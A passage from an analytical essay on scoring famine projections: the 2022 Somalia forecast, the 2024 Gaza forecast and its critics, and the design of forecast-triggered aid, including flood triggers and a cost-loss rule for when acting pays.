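Malnutrition fell everywhere, but deaths rose in the camps, and the death rate among young children there passed the Famine threshold. In the Baidoa camps, families attributed 60 percent of deaths to suspected measles. The dissenting member was right that the overall death rate in the camps would stay below the threshold, but it came much closer than the member's argument implied because of measles, which the member had considered over.

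Analysts again projected Famine, this time for April to June 2023, because funding for aid ran out after March. The committee declined to endorse the projection because it considered the rains, prices, fighting and funding too uncertain that far ahead. It suggested that the analysts publish the projection with its assumptions stated and quantified. They published it as a projection of Famine if the current level of aid was not sustained, then withdrew it in February. FEWS NET's *Somalia expected to avert Famine, but the risk of Famine remains credible* (2023) replaced it with a "risk of Famine", meaning that Famine would become likely only if the next rains were very poor and aid also failed to reach the worst-affected people.

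### The case that aid prevented it

Many of the people involved concluded that aid had prevented a Famine. Global Issues' *Somalia* reported that Adam Abdelmoula, the UN's humanitarian coordinator for Somalia, credited the increase in aid in December 2022. FEWS NET's *As deaths continue to accumulate despite assistance* (2022) also credited the increase. The committee praised local communities and aid workers for keeping conditions short of Famine, but stated in an annex that it had not tried to assess the impact of the aid. It found that the areas were in Phase 4, but its explanation of why they had not reached Famine was a judgement.

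Better rains and cheaper food are the obvious rival explanations. In Baidoa the deyr rains were only 20 percent below average, after forecasts that they could be 40 percent below, and the January harvest was 32 percent below average, compared with 50 to 60 percent below for the previous three. The price of sorghum in Baidoa and maize in Qoryoley, another southern market, fell from around 19,500 shillings a kilo in July to between 10,500 and 13,000 in January.

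If Famine was coming by December, aid is the most plausible reason it did not arrive. Rain that falls in October and November produces grain in January, which is also when prices fell most sharply. In the autumn, sorghum still cost two to three times its long-term average. The rains did help sooner by filling wells, reviving pasture and giving some displaced men a reason to go back and plant, and they may have slowed the flow of people into Baidoa. But these effects were small compared with that of giving cash to most of the population in both districts.

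That argument is weaker for the Famine projected for April to June 2023. When analysts withdrew that projection in February, agencies still expected a lack of money to cut the number of people receiving food aid from 6.2 million to 2.7 million in April, so the analysts were not relying on a promise of more aid in those months. They cited the rain, the harvest, falling prices and the aid that had kept arriving through the winter. Cash aid had also caused part of the fall in prices. Nobody has separated the effects of these causes.

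Even if aid prevented a Famine, that would not show that the September projection did. *Do Famine Declarations Really Lead to Increased Funding?*, a 2023 brief from the Feinstein International Center at Tufts University, adds up the money that donors committed or paid to Somalia around each warning. The total rose from $366 million in the four months before analysts stated a risk of Famine in April 2022 to $1,107 million in the four months after. It fell to $431 million in the four months from August, when analysts made the Famine projection. Most of the money came from the United States, whose aid agency traced its decision to internal messages from FEWS NET as far back as late 2021. The Famine projection did prompt a further, smaller American grant.

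The most important warnings were therefore probably the earlier, less dramatic ones, which ordinary scoring would give little weight. The dates also make it possible that the money that paid for cash in November and December was already recorded in August. If so, part of the gap in aid plans in the September projection was a forecasting error rather than a gap that the warning closed. The brief's totals cover the whole country and every kind of aid, so they can't show how much of that money was available for Baidoa.

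The brief concludes that extra funds were at least part of the reason Somalia avoided famine in 2017 and 2022, though not the only one. Two of its three authors, Daniel Maxwell and Peter Hailey, sat on the committee that had endorsed the projection, so the brief is not an outside check, though its conclusion may still be right.

### The case that the projection was too high

Some of the error had nothing to do with aid. Forecasters correctly predicted below-average deyr rains but overestimated the shortfall. Scorers can judge this error in the ordinary way because it concerns only rainfall. A milder forecast would have given the committee one less reason to project Famine, but the committee might still have done so because it expected the worst effects of a failed deyr to come after December.

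The July survey is another reason to doubt the projection. It found few or no families with the most extreme hunger. For the projection to be right, at least 20 percent of the population had to reach that state within about five months, and malnutrition and deaths had to exceed their thresholds. This had happened in 2011, so it was plausible. But 2011 was the committee's only such case, and purchasing power had collapsed suddenly then, whereas in 2022 it had declined over two years while cash programmes softened the effect.

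However, about half of Baidoa's population was already receiving aid in July, and conditions were still getting worse. FEWS NET marked the area "Emergency!", which means its analysts expected Famine there without the aid. A survey of people receiving aid is weak evidence of how they would fare after losing it.

The October survey, which found that malnutrition had fallen, does not show that the projection was too high, because the analysts had expected aid to continue through October and collapse afterwards. They too would have expected Phase 4 in October. The December surveys do bear on the projection, but by then the expected collapse in aid had not happened.

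In effect, analysts forecast Famine if aid fell away. Aid did not fall away, so the outcome neither confirms nor refutes the forecast. Analysts did not publish the phase they would expect if aid stayed at the October level or rose. If they had, scorers could have counted a projection of Phase 4 as a hit and a projection of Famine as a clear miss. The committee came close when it wrote that only a substantial, well-targeted increase in aid would prevent excessive deaths, but that statement does not specify a phase.

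FEWS NET's rule is to count only planned and likely aid, so this kind of error is likely whenever a warning brings in new money, even if analysts follow the rule.

### Deaths below the thresholds

The committee's warning about "not quite famine" largely proved correct, though on a smaller scale than it feared. *From insight to action*, a study led by the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine with UNICEF and WHO, estimated 43,000 excess deaths in Somalia in 2022, half of them among children under five. A later estimate put the toll at about 71,000 by mid-2024. Nearly 260,000 people died in the famine of 2010–12. The London researchers found that most of the deaths from the drought happened outside the small pockets in Phase 5, among the much larger number of people who spent many months in Phases 3 and 4.

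There is some reason to think that the projection was right and that surveyors failed to record the Famine. The October death rate in the Baidoa camps was 1.84 per 10,000 a day, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.24 to 2.73, so the true rate may well have been above the Famine threshold of 2. The surveyors also worked from a list of sites set up between April and July, which left out the newest and unregistered camps, where informants described the worst conditions. Almost no numbers came from al-Shabaab's territory, where people told interviewers that they had never known such hunger.

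But deaths are only one of the three Famine tests. In the Baidoa camps, malnutrition was 21.2 percent, well below the 30 percent threshold, and the committee saw no sign that a fifth of the people were in Phase 5. Malnutrition was higher, at 24.4 percent, among families who had arrived within the previous few months, though the sample was small and the interval reached 32.5 percent. Some unsurveyed camps or villages may have had Famine conditions. But calling the three areas as a whole a missed Famine requires assuming that the people who weren't surveyed were much worse off than those who were.

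The deaths recorded in the camps also include some that happened elsewhere, because surveyors asked about the previous 60 days and families reported children who had died at home or on the road. Migration may also explain part of the fall in rural malnutrition. If the families with the sickest children left for Baidoa, malnutrition rates in the villages would fall even if no one there had recovered.

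### What the death estimates measure

The estimate of 43,000 excess deaths in 2022 can't show whether the aid worked or failed, because the researchers didn't estimate how many people would have died without it. They used results from 238 surveys to build a statistical model that predicted death rates for the districts and months without a survey. The model used data on conflict, measles and malaria, admissions of severely malnourished children, and what wages and livestock would buy. The researchers then compared the estimated deaths in 2022 with the number there would have been at 2015–16 death rates.

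Write $D_{\text{none}}$ for the deaths in a Somalia without the crisis, $D_{\text{actual}}$ for the deaths that happened, and $D_{\text{no aid}}$ for the deaths in the same crisis without aid. Then

$$\text{excess deaths} = D_{\text{actual}} - D_{\text{none}}, \qquad \text{deaths averted} = D_{\text{no aid}} - D_{\text{actual}}.$$

The researchers estimated excess deaths. The number of deaths that aid prevented depends on $D_{\text{no aid}}$, which their calculation does not include. An excess of 43,000 deaths is consistent with a response that saved nobody and with one that saved 200,000 people.

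The result also depends on which years are treated as normal. Measured against death rates from 2019 to 2021, the excess for 2022 is 24,200, a little over half as large. Neither baseline is obviously right, but the later one includes the first phase of the drought, which began with the poor rains of late 2020, so it will understate the drought's effect. The researchers add that their intervals are wide and that the model may underestimate deaths in the last months of 2022, when Famine was projected.

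To estimate deaths averted, researchers would need a model with the amount of aid as an input, so that they could set it to zero. The estimate would be confounded because donors send the most aid where the most people are dying, so in a simple model, more aid would probably be associated with more deaths. Admissions of malnourished children pose a similar problem, because they rise both when hunger spreads and when an agency opens a clinic.

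### 2011, 2017 and 2026

In practice people judge the 2022 response by comparing it with other droughts, usually starting with 2011. Analysts had warned for about 11 months before the UN declared a famine that July, but little aid came until then. According to the Feinstein brief, donors gave $94 million in the four months before the declaration and $1,028 million in the four months after. Aid was delayed partly because American and other counter-terrorism rules restricted it in areas under al-Shabaab, until negotiators found a way round them at about the time of the declaration.

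In January 2017 analysts projected another famine in Somalia. This time donors responded, and funding rose from $202 million in the four months before the projection to $570 million in the four months after. Much of the increase came from the British government. No famine followed, but the London researchers' method gives an estimate of 45,000 excess deaths for the 2017–18 crisis.

Aid was falling in 2026 as drought returned. After the rains of late 2025 failed, allAfrica's *Somalia* (2026) reported in February that 6.5 million people were acutely food insecure, nearly double the number a year earlier. FEWS NET (2025) expected that, after funding cuts, aid would reach only 5 to 10 percent of the people in need in the last two months of 2025. FEWS NET (2026) thought planned aid would be enough to prevent worse outcomes in only a few camps. According to Oxfam, the UN planned to help 2.4 million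 of the 4.8 million people it judged to be in need in 2026.

The projections then erred in the opposite direction from 2022. The IPC's May release, *Somalia* (2026), put 6 million people in Phase 3 or worse between April and June, over half a million more than the first projection for those months. The IPC (2026) attributed the difference to poor rains rather than the loss of aid. The earlier projection had assumed average or better gu rains, but they came late and fell short. The IPC also found a risk of Famine in Burhakaba if the rains failed, prices soared and aid fell below expectations. ARY News' *Parts of Somalia face famine risk for first time since 2022* reported that more than 37 percent of young children there were acutely malnourished, which is above the Famine threshold for malnutrition.

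By the middle of the year, flooding was the main fear because forecasters expected El Niño to bring heavy deyr rains. FEWS NET wrote in June that floods as bad as those of 1997 or 2019 would probably lead to Famine. The IPC's September release, *Somalia* (2026), projected 5.4 million people in Phase 3 or worse for October to December, including nearly 26,000 displaced people in Baidoa in Phase 5. It also identified a risk of Famine in Baidoa's camps if flooding and displacement were worse than expected.

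allAfrica's *Somalia* (2026), a copy of the UN's report, dates the newest update to 25 November 2026. In the IPC's November release, *Somalia* (2026), analysts no longer saw a risk of Famine in Baidoa because the severe floods had not come. The camps stay in Phase 4 until the end of the year, and the national figure falls slightly, to 5.3 million. None of the year's releases announced a Famine.

This withdrawn warning is easier to interpret than the one in 2022, whose conditions included the aid itself. The danger here depended on a flood, which aid does not prevent, so anyone can check whether the condition was met.

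### Four episodes as a counterfactual

The four droughts line up in a way that seems to answer the question.

| | Money and aid | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Little until the declaration in July, then a tenfold rise | Famine; nearly 260,000 deaths in 2010–12 |
| 2017 | Nearly tripled after the projection in January | No Famine; about 45,000 excess deaths in 2017–18 |
| 2022 | Tripled after the risk statement in April | No Famine classified; about 43,000 excess deaths in 2022 |
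| 2026 | Falling, with half of those in need in the UN's plan | Emergency in Baidoa's camps; no Famine announced by late November |

If aid made no difference and one of the three finished episodes was bound to end in famine, there would still be a one in three chance that it was the one with late aid. Counting alone can't provide stronger evidence than that from three cases. Adding 2026 weakens the evidence, because two of the four episodes then have little aid, and chance alone would put the single famine in one of those two half the time.

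The count leaves out other differences between the episodes, and these do not all point the same way. The drought before 2022 lasted longer than the one before 2011, which makes the absence of Famine more impressive. But in 2022 purchasing power fell more gradually, the new government was a more willing partner for aid agencies, and cash transfers were already running. In 2011 the obstacles that held up aid may also have worsened hunger in other ways, for instance by keeping traders out. The 2011 and 2022 verdicts rest on different evidence, because analysts in 2011 had none of the household hunger scores used in 2022 and judged food access from prices, livestock losses and harvests. All four episodes were chosen because someone feared a famine, and a list that included 2020, when a UN fund released money for Somalia on the basis of a forecast, might look different.

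The comparison still shows that a Somali drought with a Famine projection does not have to end in Famine, and the large gap in deaths between 2010–12 and the later crises is hard to explain by weather alone. But it can't be used to estimate the probability that Famine would have come in December 2022 without the cash. A forecaster would need that probability to claim credit for an averted event.

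Comparing places within the 2022 crisis holds more of the background constant. Food aid reached 94 percent of people in Baidoa from October to December but only 35 percent in Mogadishu, and it had already been far more widespread in Baidoa over the summer. Between July and October, malnutrition measured by children's weight for height fell by about a quarter in the Baidoa camps and by less than a tenth in Mogadishu's, as one would expect if aid was working. Measured by children's upper-arm circumference, however, malnutrition fell by similar amounts, 31 percent in Baidoa and 27 percent in Mogadishu. Deaths rose by about two thirds in both places.

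## Gaza: the famine projected for spring 2024

The Somali projection depended on how much money donors would send, while the main unknown in Gaza was how much food would get in during the war, with Israel controlling the crossings. In March 2024 the IPC's Famine Review Committee projected that Famine would begin in northern Gaza by the end of May. In late June it concluded that the evidence did not indicate Famine. The committee attributed this to far more food arriving than the projection had assumed. Critics responded that analysts had undercounted the food from the start.

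### From the December warning to the June review

The committee first reviewed Gaza in December 2023, in the third month of the war between Israel and Hamas. It warned of a risk of Famine up to early May 2024, growing with each day of heavy fighting and restricted aid. This was a worst-case statement, so the absence of Famine by May is only weak evidence that it was wrong.

Analysts could not decide whether to project Phase 4 (Emergency) or Phase 5 (Famine) for the two northern governorates, North Gaza and Gaza, and asked the IPC Famine Review Committee for guidance. The committee chose Famine in a review published on 18 March (IPC Famine Review Committee, 2024). It estimated that the food entering the north in January and February covered at most 10 to 15 percent of people's calorie needs. Nearly 85 percent of households reached there by phone reported very severe hunger. Acute malnutrition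 among young children in North Gaza, measured by arm circumference, had risen from about 1 percent before the war to 6.8 to 9.1 percent in January and 12.4 to 16.5 percent in February. The committee thought that the overall death rate had probably not yet reached the Famine threshold, but expected it to do so soon.

The IPC's *Gaza Strip* (2024), a summary released the same day, lists the assumptions for the north without quantifying them: fighting would continue at its current intensity, humanitarian access was "likely to remain very low", and civil unrest would keep getting worse.

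FEWS NET then analysed conditions in April and concluded that Famine was already under way in the north, with reasonable evidence. The IPC Famine Review Committee's *Review of the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) IPC-Compatible Analysis* (2024), published on 4 June, did not endorse that conclusion. FEWS NET had no household survey from April, so its analysts estimated food supplies, inferred malnutrition partly from those estimates, and then inferred deaths from malnutrition. They based the inference about deaths on Somalia, where very high death rates had accompanied high malnutrition. The committee thought the comparison was unsafe because Somali children had been malnourished for longer than children in Gaza and far fewer of them had been vaccinated. Many of the Somalis who died in 2011 had also travelled long distances to reach camps.

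*Expert Panel Rejects Claims of Famine in Northern Gaza* (2024), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, presented the review as a rejection. The committee's conclusion was weaker. It did not find FEWS NET's analysis plausible, because the evidence was too uncertain, and it could not determine whether the north had crossed the Famine thresholds in April.

Three weeks later, with data from May and early June, the IPC Famine Review Committee (2024) found that the evidence did not indicate Famine anywhere in Gaza. It accepted a classification of Phase 4 for the whole Strip. Conditions in the north had changed a great deal since the winter:

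| Northern Gaza | January–February 2024 | May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Households that received aid | Under 10% (February) | Over 80% |
| Households with poor food consumption | 87.5% | 13% |
| Households reporting very severe hunger | Nearly 85% | 14% |
| Young children acutely malnourished, by arm circumference | 12.4–16.5% (February) | 1% |

The May figure probably understates malnutrition. It came from four centres that were also handing out high-energy biscuits, and staff may have measured children who had been eating them for weeks. The evidence on deaths is firmer. Interviewers recorded 42 deaths among 5,707 people since the start of January, or 0.55 deaths per 10,000 people a day, against a Famine threshold of 2. But this rate is an average over about four and a half months, so it could hide a short peak in the north.

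Some critics think even Phase 4 was too high. *Review of Gaza Famine Reports* (2024), by UKLFI, a British group of pro-Israel lawyers, points out that a death rate of 0.55 falls in the range for Phase 3 (Crisis). The committee gave more weight to food and accepted an estimate that 20 percent of northern households were still in Phase 5. If UKLFI is right, the March projection was two phases too high instead of one.

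### How much food reached the north

UKLFI's main complaint is that the March projection left out food brought in by private traders, which Israel's foreign ministry said was most of the supply to the north. It also cites a working paper by Israel's health ministry and several Israeli universities. They calculated that food entering Gaza between January and April 2024 averaged 3,268 kilocalories per person a day, over 50 percent more than the humanitarian standard of 2,100.

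Caner (2024), in *The Misleading Reports of the UN Over Famine in Gaza*, compared two counts of aid trucks. By the end of June the UN had counted 28,818 and COGAT, the Israeli body that coordinates aid to Gaza, 38,212. For most of that time the UN counted only the trucks that its staff saw at two southern crossings. It missed trucks that entered the north directly, as well as airdrops and much of the private trade.

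The committee's review of FEWS NET supports part of this case. FEWS NET had counted aid but not the flour and other ingredients that the World Food Programme supplied to bakeries, because the bakeries sold their bread. It had also left out commercial food, because of the difficulty of estimating how many calories it supplied and how much of it people received free of charge. The committee added both:

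| What the estimate includes | Share of calorie needs covered in northern Gaza, April 2024 |
|---|---|
| FEWS NET: aid without the bakery supplies | 59–63% |
| Committee: aid with the bakery supplies | 75% |
| Committee: aid, bakery supplies and a low estimate of commercial food | 109% |
| Committee: aid, bakery supplies and a high estimate of commercial food | 157% |

These are estimates of the food available, not of what people ate. The committee accepted that much of the commercial food was probably out of reach for the poorest, but thought that at least some people could probably get some of it.

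This review concerned FEWS NET's April analysis, although UKLFI treats it as a correction of the March one. The evidence that analysts undercounted supplies *before* the March projection is much weaker. The 3,268-kilocalorie figure covers the whole Strip and averages four months in which supplies were rising, whereas the projection concerned the north, which few convoys could reach. The Israeli researchers wrote that they had studied only how much food was available and that reliable data on its distribution were still needed. The truck counts differed by 811 in April and by more than 3,500 in May, so much of the gap that Caner describes arose after the committee made its projection.

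The committee's estimate of 10 to 15 percent is the weak point on the other side, because the committee did not show how it calculated the figure. If it missed private deliveries in January and February, the true figure was higher. But the household interviews, which do not depend on truck counts, also show extreme hunger in those months.

Whichever count is right, access did not remain very low. Even FEWS NET's figures, which leave out the most, rose from 9 percent of calorie needs in February to about 35 percent in March and 60 percent in April. The committee's estimate for March, which includes commercial food, was 59 to 110 percent. The committee published its assumption about access in March, using data up to 10 March, and the assumption was already failing that month. The assumption about fighting in the north held, and civil unrest appears to have eased after February.

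Some of the criticism came before the outcome was known. According to FDD's *Israel Disputes Report of Imminent Famine in Gaza* (2024), COGAT rejected the projection on 29 March, two months before the deadline. Because Israel decided what to let through, COGAT was better placed than the analysts to know how much food would enter, and Israel could make COGAT's view come true.

### Was the forecast right given its assumptions?

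A food supply of 10 to 15 percent of needs is 210 to 315 kilocalories per person a day. People in the north were also eating stored food, animal feed and whatever they could dig out of ruined buildings, but all of these were running out. If these conditions had lasted until the end of May, it seems very likely that Famine would have followed. They did not last, so this can't be checked, and there are several reasons to doubt it.

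The trend in malnutrition came from two rounds of screening children aged 6 to 23 months in one governorate. The committee had to adjust the results for age and extrapolate them to March. It had no malnutrition data for the other governorate, where most people in the north were living.

FEWS NET's April analysis also comes close to rerunning the projection with more food. Its analysts raised their estimate of supplies to about 60 percent of needs and still concluded that there was Famine. They were a separate team but worked from much of the same evidence. Either the food they left out explains the gap between the projection and the outcome, or analysts underestimated how long people could survive on such supplies.

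The projections for the rest of the Strip offer another check, because there one of the main assumptions came true. Analysts had assumed an Israeli ground offensive in Rafah, the southernmost governorate, and it began on 6 May. The table gives the analysts' estimates of the share of people in Phase 5. The committee found them plausible, except that it thought the June figure for Rafah should be slightly lower:

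| | Projected in March, for mid-March to mid-July | Estimated in June, for May to mid-June |
|---|---|---|
| Northern governorates | 70% | 20% |
| Deir al-Balah and Khan Younis | 50% | 15% |
| Rafah | 45% | 15% |

Scored by phase alone, the two southern rows are hits, since analysts projected Emergency there and later found it. But the analysts had overestimated the share of people in the worst condition by a factor of at least three. The south is not a clean test either, because food deliveries there had also risen in March and April, and the June estimates relied partly on interviews about the weeks before a million people fled Rafah.

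In the conclusions of its March review, the committee wrote that Famine was imminent unless the fighting stopped immediately and the north got full access to food, medicine and other essentials. Neither happened, and on the June evidence Famine did not come, so the statement was wrong if read literally. The increase in food does not change this, because it fell well short of full access. In the same summary, however, the committee wrote that Famine might be "avoided in the near term" without those steps. The separate assumption that access would stay very low did fail. The committee had described what would happen with very little access and how full access could prevent Famine, but not what would happen with access in between, as in April.

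### Did the warning bring the food?

Even if more food prevented a Famine, the projection may not have caused the increase in food. Caner argues that UN figures and the IPC's findings formed the basis of Security Council resolutions, and that the International Court of Justice relied on the famine prediction when it issued orders to Israel. Caner presents this as harm done by a misleading report, but a warning could also plausibly get crossings opened this way.

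It is unclear how much of the food would have arrived without the famine warnings. Airdrops into the north began on 26 February, the United States announced its plan for a floating pier on 7 March, and 11 private food trucks entered the north the same day. These steps came before the projection of 18 March, although the December warning could have contributed to them. Israel opened extra crossings into the north during March and April. Neither the committee nor its critics trace any of these decisions to either warning.

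### Can "our assumptions changed" excuse any forecast?

UKLFI pointed out that the committee issued a new warning as the previous one lapsed. In June, after months of improvement, the committee wrote that the risk of Famine was at least as high as at any time in the previous nine months, and that it would persist while the conflict continued and access was restricted. UKLFI objected that the committee gave neither a probability nor a method. The complaint is fair, because the warning would have looked right if Famine had followed, and if it had not, the committee could have said that access had improved or that it had warned only of a risk.

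The defence of the March projection has the same weakness in principle. Someone who forecasts Famine "if access remains very low", and decides afterwards what counts as very low, can never be wrong. In this case the defence has support, because food supplies rose in every count. Caner even stresses that the UN and Israeli figures both nearly doubled between February and April. But the committee deserves no credit for this, because it left "very low" undefined, and the phrase could have meant 5 percent of needs or 50.

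Analysts could make it checkable by attaching numbers to the assumptions in advance. Suppose they had published this in March (the figures are invented):

| Food reaching the north in April, as a share of needs | Chance of this happening | Chance of Famine by the end of May if it does |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30% | 85% | 80% |
| 30–70% | 12% | 40% |
| Over 70% | 3% | 5% |

Together these give an overall chance of Famine of about 73 percent. If no Famine follows, the Brier score is $0.73^2$, or 0.53, which is very bad. Scorers can then look for the source of the error. The committee's estimates put April's food above 70 percent of needs, and for that row the analysts had given Famine a 5 percent chance, which scores 0.0025, close to perfect. Their mistake was in forecasting access, since they had given that much food only a 3 percent chance.

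A rival team that also forecast 73 percent overall, but gave 73 percent in every row, would get the same overall score of 0.53. If it argued that its assumptions had changed, scorers could reply that it had also given Famine a 73 percent chance at this level of food.

Scorers would have to agree beforehand on how to measure the food. With FEWS NET's count of about 60 percent, April falls in the middle row, where the first team's score is 0.16. One case also proves little, because a forecaster can be right in one row by luck. Over many crises, separate scores would show whether analysts usually go wrong about hunger or about aid, and whether their errors tend in one direction. In Somalia in 2022 and in Gaza in 2024, analysts expected much less food aid than arrived. If that keeps happening, analysts can't excuse a missed forecast by saying "our assumptions changed", because the assumptions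 are the fault.

When actual conditions match none of the published scenarios, analysts can rerun the projection using the deliveries that took place. They apply the rule that originally converted food supplies into malnutrition and deaths, and check whether it gives the outcome that followed. The March projection was an expert judgement, so it has no rule to rerun, and the experts would now be repeating it with knowledge of the outcome. A team could avoid this problem by writing down its rule when it makes the projection. Researchers in London and at Johns Hopkins University came closer to doing this in February 2024 with a model that projected deaths in Gaza under several scenarios. The committee found the model useful for showing the direction of change, but thought that events had already departed from some of its assumptions about food and malnutrition.

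The June review was better in this respect because it tied its scenarios to past aid levels, which scorers can look up. Its most likely scenario for the north assumed that aid would stay near its March and April levels. Its worst case for Deir al-Balah and Khan Younis assumed deliveries as low as those in the north between December and February. However, the committee's estimates of food in the north for March and April range from 59 to 157 percent of needs.

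### The Famine of 2025 and the ceasefire

On 22 August 2025 the IPC reported that Famine was under way in Gaza City. Israel National News reported that Israel's foreign ministry demanded a retraction and accused the IPC of using "made-up data". The IPC was assessing existing conditions, so if it was wrong, changed assumptions would not excuse the error.

The 2025 Famine also comes closest to testing the committee's 2024 forecast. Israel halted all supplies for about eleven weeks in spring 2025, and Famine followed in part of the same area. This makes it more plausible that the north would have reached Famine in 2024 if access had stayed very low. But by August 2025 people had lived through 22 months of war and were probably weaker than in 2024, so the same shortage could have done more damage.

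The August analysis also projected that Famine would spread south to Deir al-Balah and Khan Younis by the end of September. If it did not spread, the ceasefire between Israel and Hamas can't be the reason, because it began in October, but an earlier change in aid might be. *Famine warnings return to Gaza* (deHahn, 2026) reports that Israel let in food after international pressure in August. The IPC's next full analysis, in December, looked at the weeks after the ceasefire and found no area in Famine, so scoring the August projection against it would mostly measure the effect of the ceasefire. A fair score would need the amount of food that analysts assumed for September, the amount that arrived, and a survey of the two areas in that month.

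Conditions had improved further by the time of the IPC's 23 July 2026 release. Arab News' *Food insecurity has improved in Gaza, but the gains are fragile* (2026) reported that the IPC credited less fighting and Israel's decision to allow in more aid. The committee had named both drivers in 2024, but they changed together, so we can't tell from this improvement how much each contributed. More than 1.2 million people were still in severe food insecurity, according to Halabi (2026), in *'Severe conditions in Gaza'?*, and COGAT again rejected the IPC's method.

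The July release also projected that two-thirds of Gaza's population might face acute hunger by the end of the year, which scorers will soon be able to check. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Two-thirds of Gaza May Face Acute Hunger by Year-end Despite Improvements* (2026) attributes this to a shortage of funds that was forcing agencies to cut aid. In October, however, deHahn reported that bakeries were closing because Israel was letting in less flour. Elia (2026), in *La ONU alerta*, reported on 30 November that the UN still expected 67 percent of the population, or 1.4 million people, to remain in a food crisis. If assessors find about that many at the end of the year, a scorer who checks only the headcount will mark the projection as correct, even if the cause was restrictions at the crossings and not the funding shortage the analysts expected.

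## Forecast-triggered aid in Somalia and Kenya

In Gaza nobody could show which food deliveries the famine warnings had brought about. Agencies that use a trigger settle that question in advance by writing down which forecast will release which money. They can also test the trigger on past forecasts before they use it. Such testing works fairly well for floods but much less well for hunger, because past aid has already altered the record that a hunger trigger is tested against.

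### Building a flood trigger

*Action-based flood forecasting for triggering humanitarian action* (Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues, 2016) describes a pilot in north-eastern Uganda. The team began with what the Uganda Red Cross could do between a forecast and a flood. The Red Cross chose to hand out jerrycans, soap and chlorine tablets, dig trenches around homes, and move food to high ground. Handing out supplies and digging trenches take four days and moving food takes seven, so the forecasts had to reach that far ahead. The team dropped evacuation because about a quarter of the disaster managers it consulted would never accept evacuating people for a flood that did not come.

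Next they had to choose the river flow that would count as a flood. Nobody had measured the river level at which damage starts, so they compared one river's simulated flow from 2009 to 2014 with flood reports in humanitarian databases and newspapers. They chose the 95th percentile, the flow the river exceeds on only 5 percent of days. The simulated flow exceeded that threshold in 2010, 2011 and 2012, when floods were reported, but not in 2013 or 2014, when none were. With a threshold below the 93rd percentile, some years without a disaster would have counted as flood years.

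The team then replayed old forecasts. The Global Flood Awareness System, which covers the whole world, runs 51 versions of each forecast, and the share of them that pass the danger level gives the probability of a flood. For any trigger probability, the past days fall into four groups:

| | Flood follows | No flood follows |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast reaches the trigger | Hit ($a$) | False alarm ($b$) |
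| Forecast stays below the trigger | Miss ($c$) | Correct rejection ($d$) |

The team made one change to ordinary scoring. Chlorine tablets last a household 30 days, so a family is still prepared if the flood arrives five days later than forecast. The team therefore counted a hit if a flood came at any point in those 30 days, and allowed no second activation until the 30 days had passed.

Finally, the researchers had to choose the forecast probability that would trigger action. The disaster managers said they would accept acting in vain about half the time. With only about five and a half years of river data, a trigger might meet that standard by luck, so the researchers resampled the record 10,000 times to see how often it would fail. With a 30 percent trigger, false alarms exceeded half of all activations in 24 percent of the samples, compared with 19 percent for a 50 percent trigger and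 18 percent for a 70 percent trigger. Raising the trigger reduced this risk only slightly, and the measure does not count the extra floods that a higher trigger would miss.

The trigger first fired in November 2015, and one of the project areas reported flooding afterwards. As with other river forecasts, scorers can count this as a hit, and if no flood follows an activation, they know the agency acted in vain.

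### When acting pays

The 50 percent limit came from asking people how they felt about false alarms, and Coughlan de Perez and colleagues warn that people often say "50 percent" when they are unsure. A rule based on costs is better grounded. In *Forecast-based financing*, Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues (2015) compare what an agency spends and loses with and without a trigger. Their formula assumes that timely action prevents the whole loss. They point out that this leaves out the chance that the action fails, but that chance is easy to add to the formula.

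Suppose the probability of a disaster is $p$, acting costs $C$, the disaster would cause a loss $L$, and acting prevents a share $e$ of that loss. Without action the expected loss is $pL$. With action, the agency pays $C$ and still expects to lose $p(1-e)L$. Acting is better when

$$pL > C + p(1-e)L, \qquad \text{which simplifies to} \qquad p > \frac{C}{eL}.$$

With $C = 20$, $L = 100$ and $e = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.4. If an agency acts 100 times at that probability, it spends 2,000. Disaster strikes about 40 times, and the aid saves 50 each time, which is also 2,000. So up to 60 percent of activations can be in vain before the agency loses on balance.

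Acting in vain can have extra costs, such as returning supplies to a warehouse or losing people's trust in the warnings. If these add 10 to the cost of each activation in vain, the threshold rises to 0.5.

The threshold also depends heavily on $e$. If the aid prevents 70 percent of the loss, the agency should act at a probability of 0.29, and if it prevents 30 percent, it should wait for 0.67. Tests of past forecasts cannot measure $e$. Researchers have tried to measure it for early cash in Bangladesh and Nigeria. Lopez, Coughlan de Perez and colleagues (2020) argue in *Bridging forecast verification and humanitarian decisions* that decision-makers should be able to check whether a threshold holds up across all the plausible costs and losses of an action.

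A less reliable forecast can justify an action if the action costs little. In a pilot of flood alerts in England and Wales, flooding followed 9 of 36 advisories, or 25 percent. If a flood would cause a loss of 100 and aid would prevent half of it, an agency should not spend 20 on aid after such an advisory. It could spend 10, because that is worthwhile when the chance of flooding is above 20 percent.

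Applying the rule to an average can justify activations that lose money. Suppose an agency's trigger fires 20 times, ten times on forecasts of 0.7 and ten times on forecasts of 0.3. Floods follow half of the activations, more than the 40 percent the agency needs. Each activation at 0.7 gains 15 on average, but each one at 0.3 loses 5. The agency would gain 150 by acting only on the stronger forecasts, but it gains 100 by acting on both. A limit on the overall share of false alarms, like the one in Uganda, can allow these losing activations because the stronger forecasts keep the overall share within the limit.

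### Good and bad hunger triggers can leave the same record

All of this assumes that agencies can count how often the disaster would have happened without aid. They can't do this once they act on a forecast of hunger, because a survey afterwards can't show whether the aid averted a crisis or no crisis was coming.

Three invented triggers have each fired 100 times. Aid costs 20 each time, a crisis causes a loss of 100, and the aid either prevents a crisis completely or does nothing.

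| Crises that would have come without aid | Share the aid prevents | Crises recorded | Crises averted | Activations in vain | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | None | 20 | 0 | 80 | −2,000 |
| 40 | Half | 20 | 20 | 60 | 0 |
| 80 | Three quarters | 20 | 60 | 20 | +4,000 |

In every row, 20 crises follow 100 activations, so a scorer would report 80 percent false alarms whether the trigger's aid money was all wasted or prevented 60 crises. A 50 percent limit on false alarms would rule out all three triggers.

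Forecasts are easier to score when the trigger does not fire. If no other aid arrives, the district's outcome is what happens without aid, and a crisis there is a miss. But a trigger that always releases aid above its threshold leaves no cases where the forecast was high and nobody acted, which would show how many activations were unnecessary.

### The UN's release of June 2020

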